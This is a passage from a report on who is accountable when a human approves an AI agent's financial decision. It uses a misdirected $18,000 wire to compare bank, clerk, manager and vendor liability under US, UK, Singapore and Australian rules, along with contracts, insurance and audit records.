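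A spending limit caps what a firm can lose on payments, even if the approver catches no errors. Acts without a monetary amount, such as filing a suspicious activity report, have no comparable cap. Software can check that the date of birth in the report matches the account and can limit how many reports the agent files in a day, but it cannot reduce the harm from a report that accuses the wrong customer. Until firms have better automatic checks on what a filing says, they will have to rely more on approvers for filings, so they have more reason to measure how many errors those approvers catch.

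## Who answers for an approved decision

Even carefully tested approvers will miss some errors. When an error gets through, the question of who is accountable can mean who must compensate the person harmed, whom an authority or employer can punish, who must explain what happened, or who must fix the cause. A firm that names one employee for all four roles has probably picked someone who can fill only one or two of them.

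Suppose a customer asks her bank to wire $18,000 to Hill Roofing. The bank's AI agent prepares a payment to Hall Roofing, another company in the bank's records, and a junior clerk approves it. The clerk's screen shows the payee, the amount and the agent's note that both match the customer's instruction. It doesn't show the instruction itself. The agent had matched names correctly for months, but eight days before the payment its vendor updated the underlying model, and the new version accepts looser matches. The bank's head of operations had decided that one clerk's approval was enough for any wire below $25,000.

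| | Must compensate | Can face punishment | Must explain | Must fix the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Yes, the customer | Yes, if its controls were poor | Yes, to the customer and supervisors | Yes, in its own systems |
| Head of operations | Normally no | In some countries, for not taking reasonable steps | How he set the limit | The limit and the testing |
| Clerk | Normally no | Mainly from her employer | What she saw and did | No |
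| Vendor | The bank, as far as the contract provides | Rarely from a financial supervisor | What changed, if the contract requires it | The model |

### One payment, four answers

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a customer does not have to pay for a wire that her bank sent to the wrong recipient. The bank must take the $18,000 loss and try to recover the money from Hall Roofing. British payments law also makes the bank refund a customer who gave the right account details. Neither rule depends on whether a person or a model made the mistake. But if rain comes through the roof while she waits for the refund, the Code generally makes a US bank pay for the damage only if it agreed to in writing.

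The clerk will rarely have to contribute. In California, for instance, an employer may not deduct the cost of a simple mistake from an employee's wages. She could still lose her job. In Britain the regulators' conduct rules cover almost everyone who works at a bank, so the FCA could act against her too, but its guidance limits this to conduct that was deliberate or fell below what was reasonable in all the circumstances. A supervisor is more likely to act against the bank, which it can penalise for weak controls even after a prompt refund.

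Nobody in the case knows the whole explanation. The clerk can describe what she saw on her screen, the head of operations can defend the limit, and only the vendor knows what changed in the model. The bank has to put these accounts together. If its contract does not require the vendor to describe updates, the bank may have little to tell the customer beyond "a system error".

Fixing the cause also involves finding out how far the error spread. Retraining the clerk would not accomplish either. For US brokers, National Law Review's *Internal Reviews Covering the Use of AI by FINRA Associated Persons* describes a duty to find the root cause and extent of a material problem and any harm to customers. If the bank in the example sends 300 wires a day, its staff would have to recheck about 2,400 sent since the update. The vendor has to correct the model, but the bank can return to the old version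 or use rule-based software to compare each payee with the customer's instruction.

### The firm answers for its vendor

Supervisors hold a bank responsible even when a vendor caused the error. The Monetary Authority of Singapore said in October that firms "remain accountable for AI used in the services they deliver", including AI from third parties. According to The Straits Times, the regulator also expects firms' AI inventories to record who is accountable for each system.

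The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from 19 October, takes the same position without adding rules. It covers tools that a firm builds, buys or finds embedded in another system, and tools that staff use to support their decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA's message, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), is that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms or vendors. This is difficult with embedded tools, because a bank's accounting supplier can add an agent to software that the bank approved years ago.

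The customer has no contract with the vendor and had no say in choosing it, so it makes sense to hold the bank responsible, even if that seems harsh. The bank could also have tested the update on old payments before using it. The bank could not blame the agent either. Air Canada tried to disclaim responsibility for its chatbot and failed.

Britain can also directly supervise suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical third parties, meaning providers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Addleshaw Goddard reported in 2026 that this regime was in force but the Treasury had designated no providers. According to Linklaters, Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended in January that the Treasury designate major AI and cloud providers. Designation would make the supplier responsible too, but the bank would keep its own duties.

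US brokers face the same principle through existing supervision rules. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system that is reasonably designed for the firm's business. In its annual oversight report, FINRA (2025) confirms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. For agents, it suggests that firms consider:

- how to monitor what systems and data an agent can reach
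- where a person should be in the loop
- how to track the agent's actions and decisions
- what guardrails should restrict it

The report's suggestions create no new requirements. A broker does not break Rule 3110 merely by letting an AI agent act without approval. But if the agent placed unauthorised trades for three weeks before anyone noticed, FINRA could argue that the supervisory system was not reasonably designed, whether or not customers lost money.

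Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, told a conference in October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI" (IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*). The law firm Snell & Wilmer thinks they change materially once a system can take action. Both can be right, because the same rule can require different checks. A weekly review of a sample of drafts may be adequate for a writing assistant, but it comes too late for an agent that moves money.

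A broker should name the agent's supervisor in its written procedures. FINRA explained in a 2022 notice that a chief compliance officer is liable under Rule 3110 only if the firm gave the officer supervisory responsibilities and the officer failed to carry them out reasonably. By the same reasoning, a clerk does not become the agent's supervisor just by clicking approve to release a payment.

### Managers who set the limits

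Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after a financial crisis in which few executives faced personal consequences. To act against a senior manager, a regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. David Geale of the FCA told the Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*.

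If the head of operations holds a senior manager role, his case depends on how he set the $25,000 limit. He would struggle to defend it if he had copied it from a competitor without testing how many errors clerks caught, and if the vendor's update notices went to a mailbox that nobody read. He would be in a much better position if he had checked several hundred of the agent's payments, measured the clerks' catch rate, required a new test after every update, and lowered the limit when he saw approvals taking five seconds. The customer's money could go to Hall Roofing in both cases, but his duty is to take reasonable steps, and a bad outcome alone does not prove that he failed to.

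A case about an ordinary computer system gives the best idea of how a regulator might judge reliance on a vendor. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new platform, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB supervised its main supplier adequately, and that the bank had obtained too little assurance that the supplier was ready. He had relied partly on the supplier's own written confirmation. A manager who accepts a model update because the vendor's notes call it an improvement does something similar. Addleshaw Goddard also expects past cases on IT rollouts to guide how managers should consider new AI tools.

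It is less clear how much a senior manager has to understand about the model. HCR Law asks whether a general grasp of a tool is enough. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that, under the FCA's good practice, managers take reasonable steps to understand AI risks in their own areas, with expert help where they need it. That suggests the head of operations need not know how the model represents names, but should know that updates can change how it matches them. The Treasury Committee had asked for comprehensive guidance on individual accountability by the end of 2026. David Rundle of the law firm BCLP thinks the October findings do little to clarify what the FCA expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026).

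The Mills Review, commissioned by the FCA's board and published in July, found the regime robust while AI works in what it calls Operator, Collaborator and Consultant modes. No respondent wanted to change the accountability model, according to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026). The law firm TLT reports that the review raised greater concern about opacity as firms delegate more. The mode names match those on a scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which labels each level by the role left to the user. The next level on that scale is "approver", where the agent works alone and requests consent at set points. If the review uses "approver" in the same way, the regime starts to come under strain with the arrangement in the roofing case.

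The government is meanwhile cutting the regime's paperwork. Most of the regulators' first changes took effect on 24 April 2026. The Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) plans to go further through legislation:

- The Certification Regime, under which firms vet less senior staff who could cause significant harm, would leave the statute, and the regulators could replace it with their own rules.
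- Firms could appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of seeking approval first.
- The statute would no longer prescribe the content of managers' statements of responsibilities.

None of this would remove the senior manager's duty to take reasonable steps. The changes to certification could matter more for AI. Certified staff already include people who approve the deployment of trading algorithms, and the replacement rules will determine whether firms must vet people in similar roles for other agents. In July, the Bill was in committee in the House of Lords, and Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported that it was likely to become law by the end of the year. A firm should check the Bill's progress before rewriting job descriptions.

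Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has covered banks since March 2024, and insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. Its "accountable persons" must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to the firm's financial soundness and material breaches of certain laws. Under the Act, these steps include safeguards against inappropriate delegation and procedures for finding and fixing problems. Parliament presumably had delegation to people in mind, but the wording also fits delegation to an AI agent well. An accountable person who breaches the duty can lose deferred pay, and the regulators can disqualify them, but they face no fine for the breach alone.

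### When approval moves the blame

The law may put most of the responsibility on the bank and its managers, but an internal investigation often starts with the person who approved the decision. Madeleine Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it.

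One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the operators thought it was shut because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close. The operators took much of the early blame. The clerk's screen has the same flaw because it shows the agent's claim that the payment matches the instruction, but not the instruction itself.

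Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green proposes that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is justified and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. He was writing about governments, and a bank has more reason to care about errors that cost it money, though less reason to care about those that cost only its customers.

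This criticism is strongest for errors that the firm expected. In the earlier break-even example, 15 wrong payments in every 10,000 got past the approver. A bank that sets its limits on those figures has accepted those errors in advance, so if it disciplines the approver for one of them, it punishes her for performing as it expected.

But removing her name from the process would not obviously help, because people who don't have to answer for a payment have little reason to open the customer's instruction. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students using a computer's advice made fewer errors when researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In an earlier study of airline pilots, Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that imposing accountability had no effect, but pilots who felt responsible of their own accord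 checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Putting a name in a log may therefore do little unless the approver believes her judgement counts.

It is fair to blame the clerk only if she could have done better with what the bank gave her. She needs the authority to reject a payment without asking the colleague who wants it sent, and without missing a target as a result. She needs enough time to check the payments in her queue, including on the last working day of the month. She also needs the customer's instruction on the screen and a warning that the model changed last week. In the example she lacked this information, so the bank should look first at whoever designed the screen and accepted the update.

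Some conduct deserves discipline whatever the outcome, such as approving payments without opening them or lending a colleague a password. The bank can detect it by reviewing hundreds of approvals, including those that turned out well. If it reviews approvals only after a loss, it will punish an unlucky clerk and miss a colleague who reads even less before approving.

### What contracts and insurance can shift

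A contract can require the vendor to reimburse the bank, but usually not for much, because software vendors commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the bank pays $60,000 a year and a faulty update costs it $1.2 million in misdirected payments, the cap limits reimbursement to 5 per cent of the loss. A vendor earning $60,000 a year from the contract is unlikely to accept a million-dollar risk, so the bank may get more value from terms that prevent or limit the error.

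National Law Review says the OCC's November framework covers incident notices, changes to AI functions and contractual responsibility for model errors. It suggests adding AI terms to vendor contracts, including audit rights and cooperation in investigations. For the roofing payment, the most useful terms would have been two weeks' notice of the update and the right to stay on the old version during that time. The bank could then have run the new version on the previous month's wires and seen which payees changed.

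No contract with the vendor can reduce the bank's obligations to its customer or its supervisor. The vendor also cannot serve a disqualification in a manager's place or take on an officer's penalties for false certification.

Insurance may not cover an AI agent's mistakes. A crime policy typically pays when someone steals from the firm or deceives it, so it may not pay out when the bank's own agent sends money to an honest roofing company by mistake. Professional liability cover suits customers' claims better, but the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion from such policies for claims arising from AI. According to a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps. That growth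 started from a small base and is weak evidence about wrong payments, but it helps explain why insurers are cautious.

FCA rules forbid firms from insuring anyone against FCA fines or paying a fine that the FCA imposes on an employee. A bank should be careful how it describes its controls when it buys cover. If it told the insurer that a clerk checks every wire, but the logs record approvals made in two seconds, the insurer may dispute the claim.

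### Records for reconstructing the decision

All four questions are easier to answer if the bank can reconstruct the decision. The table shows the records it would need, using the roofing payment as an example.

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| The agent's proposal | Whether the agent chose Hall Roofing or someone changed the payee later |
| The evidence shown to the approver | Whether the clerk could have seen that the customer named Hill Roofing |
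| The model version, instructions and settings | Whether the error began with the update |
| The approver and her authority | Whether she was entitled to release $18,000 |
| The time taken | Whether she had time to read the proposal, and used it |
| Her reason | What she relied on, in words she wrote before anyone knew of the error |

US supervisors recommend some of these records but do not prescribe the full list. The OCC's framework refers to records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. FINRA suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and track which model version they used and when.

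The evidence shown to the approver is the easiest to lose, because many systems store a link to the customer's file, which may have changed by the time an investigator opens it. The bank should keep a copy of what the screen displayed. Without it, the log would show only that the clerk approved the wrong payee, and she could not prove that the screen never showed her the right one.

Version numbers can also be misleading, because a vendor may alter a hosted model without changing its name. The bank can detect this by giving the agent the same 200 old payments every night and comparing the answers. A drop from 200 matched payees on Monday to 188 on Tuesday would show that something had changed.

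### What supervisors were asking in October 2026

These records are also relevant to questions US supervisors were asking banks in October. According to the Reuters report in Khaleej Times, besides approvals and limits, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC asked whether banks could track and audit an agent's decisions, prevent it from exceeding its authority and shut it down. The agencies questioned banks of all sizes, in writing and orally. They were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.

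European supervisors were more worried about recovering from attacks and breakdowns. The European Central Bank had given lenders until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyber threats. One person told Reuters that supervisors were also asking euro zone banks to map where they and their suppliers used AI, and to ensure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Some firms still had significant gaps. The Bank of England was pressing for better recovery plans, and British authorities preferred to work with the industry rather than add requirements. Most of this comes from unnamed people, so it indicates what interests supervisors but is not a statement of policy.

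In a speech on 19 October, the FCA said that firms' incident reporting must extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. A bank might therefore still have something to report even if its clerks happened to stop every wrong wire transfer after an update. The FCA also plans a framework for agents covering their identity, delegated authority and accountability.

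### Enforcement so far

Regulators have already penalised firms for decisions by older kinds of algorithm. In 2022 the CFPB fined Hello Digit $2.7 million because its savings app, which moved customers' money automatically, caused overdrafts that the company had promised to avoid. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle the Massachusetts attorney general's claims that its AI underwriting put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at risk of unfair treatment. US authorities have also brought cases over firms' public statements rather than their systems' decisions. These cases involve "AI washing", which Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes as misstatements about a firm's use of AI.

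No regulator appears to have announced a penalty over an act that a language-model agent proposed and an employee approved. Confirming this would require a search of each regulator's enforcement records, and settlements do not always describe the technology clearly. FD Capital, which is a recruitment firm and not a legal authority, also writes that no enforcement case has set a precedent for how senior managers should oversee AI. Managers therefore have to infer what a regulator would consider reasonable from cases like TSB's, where the supplier's system stayed the same from week to week, as an AI agent may not.
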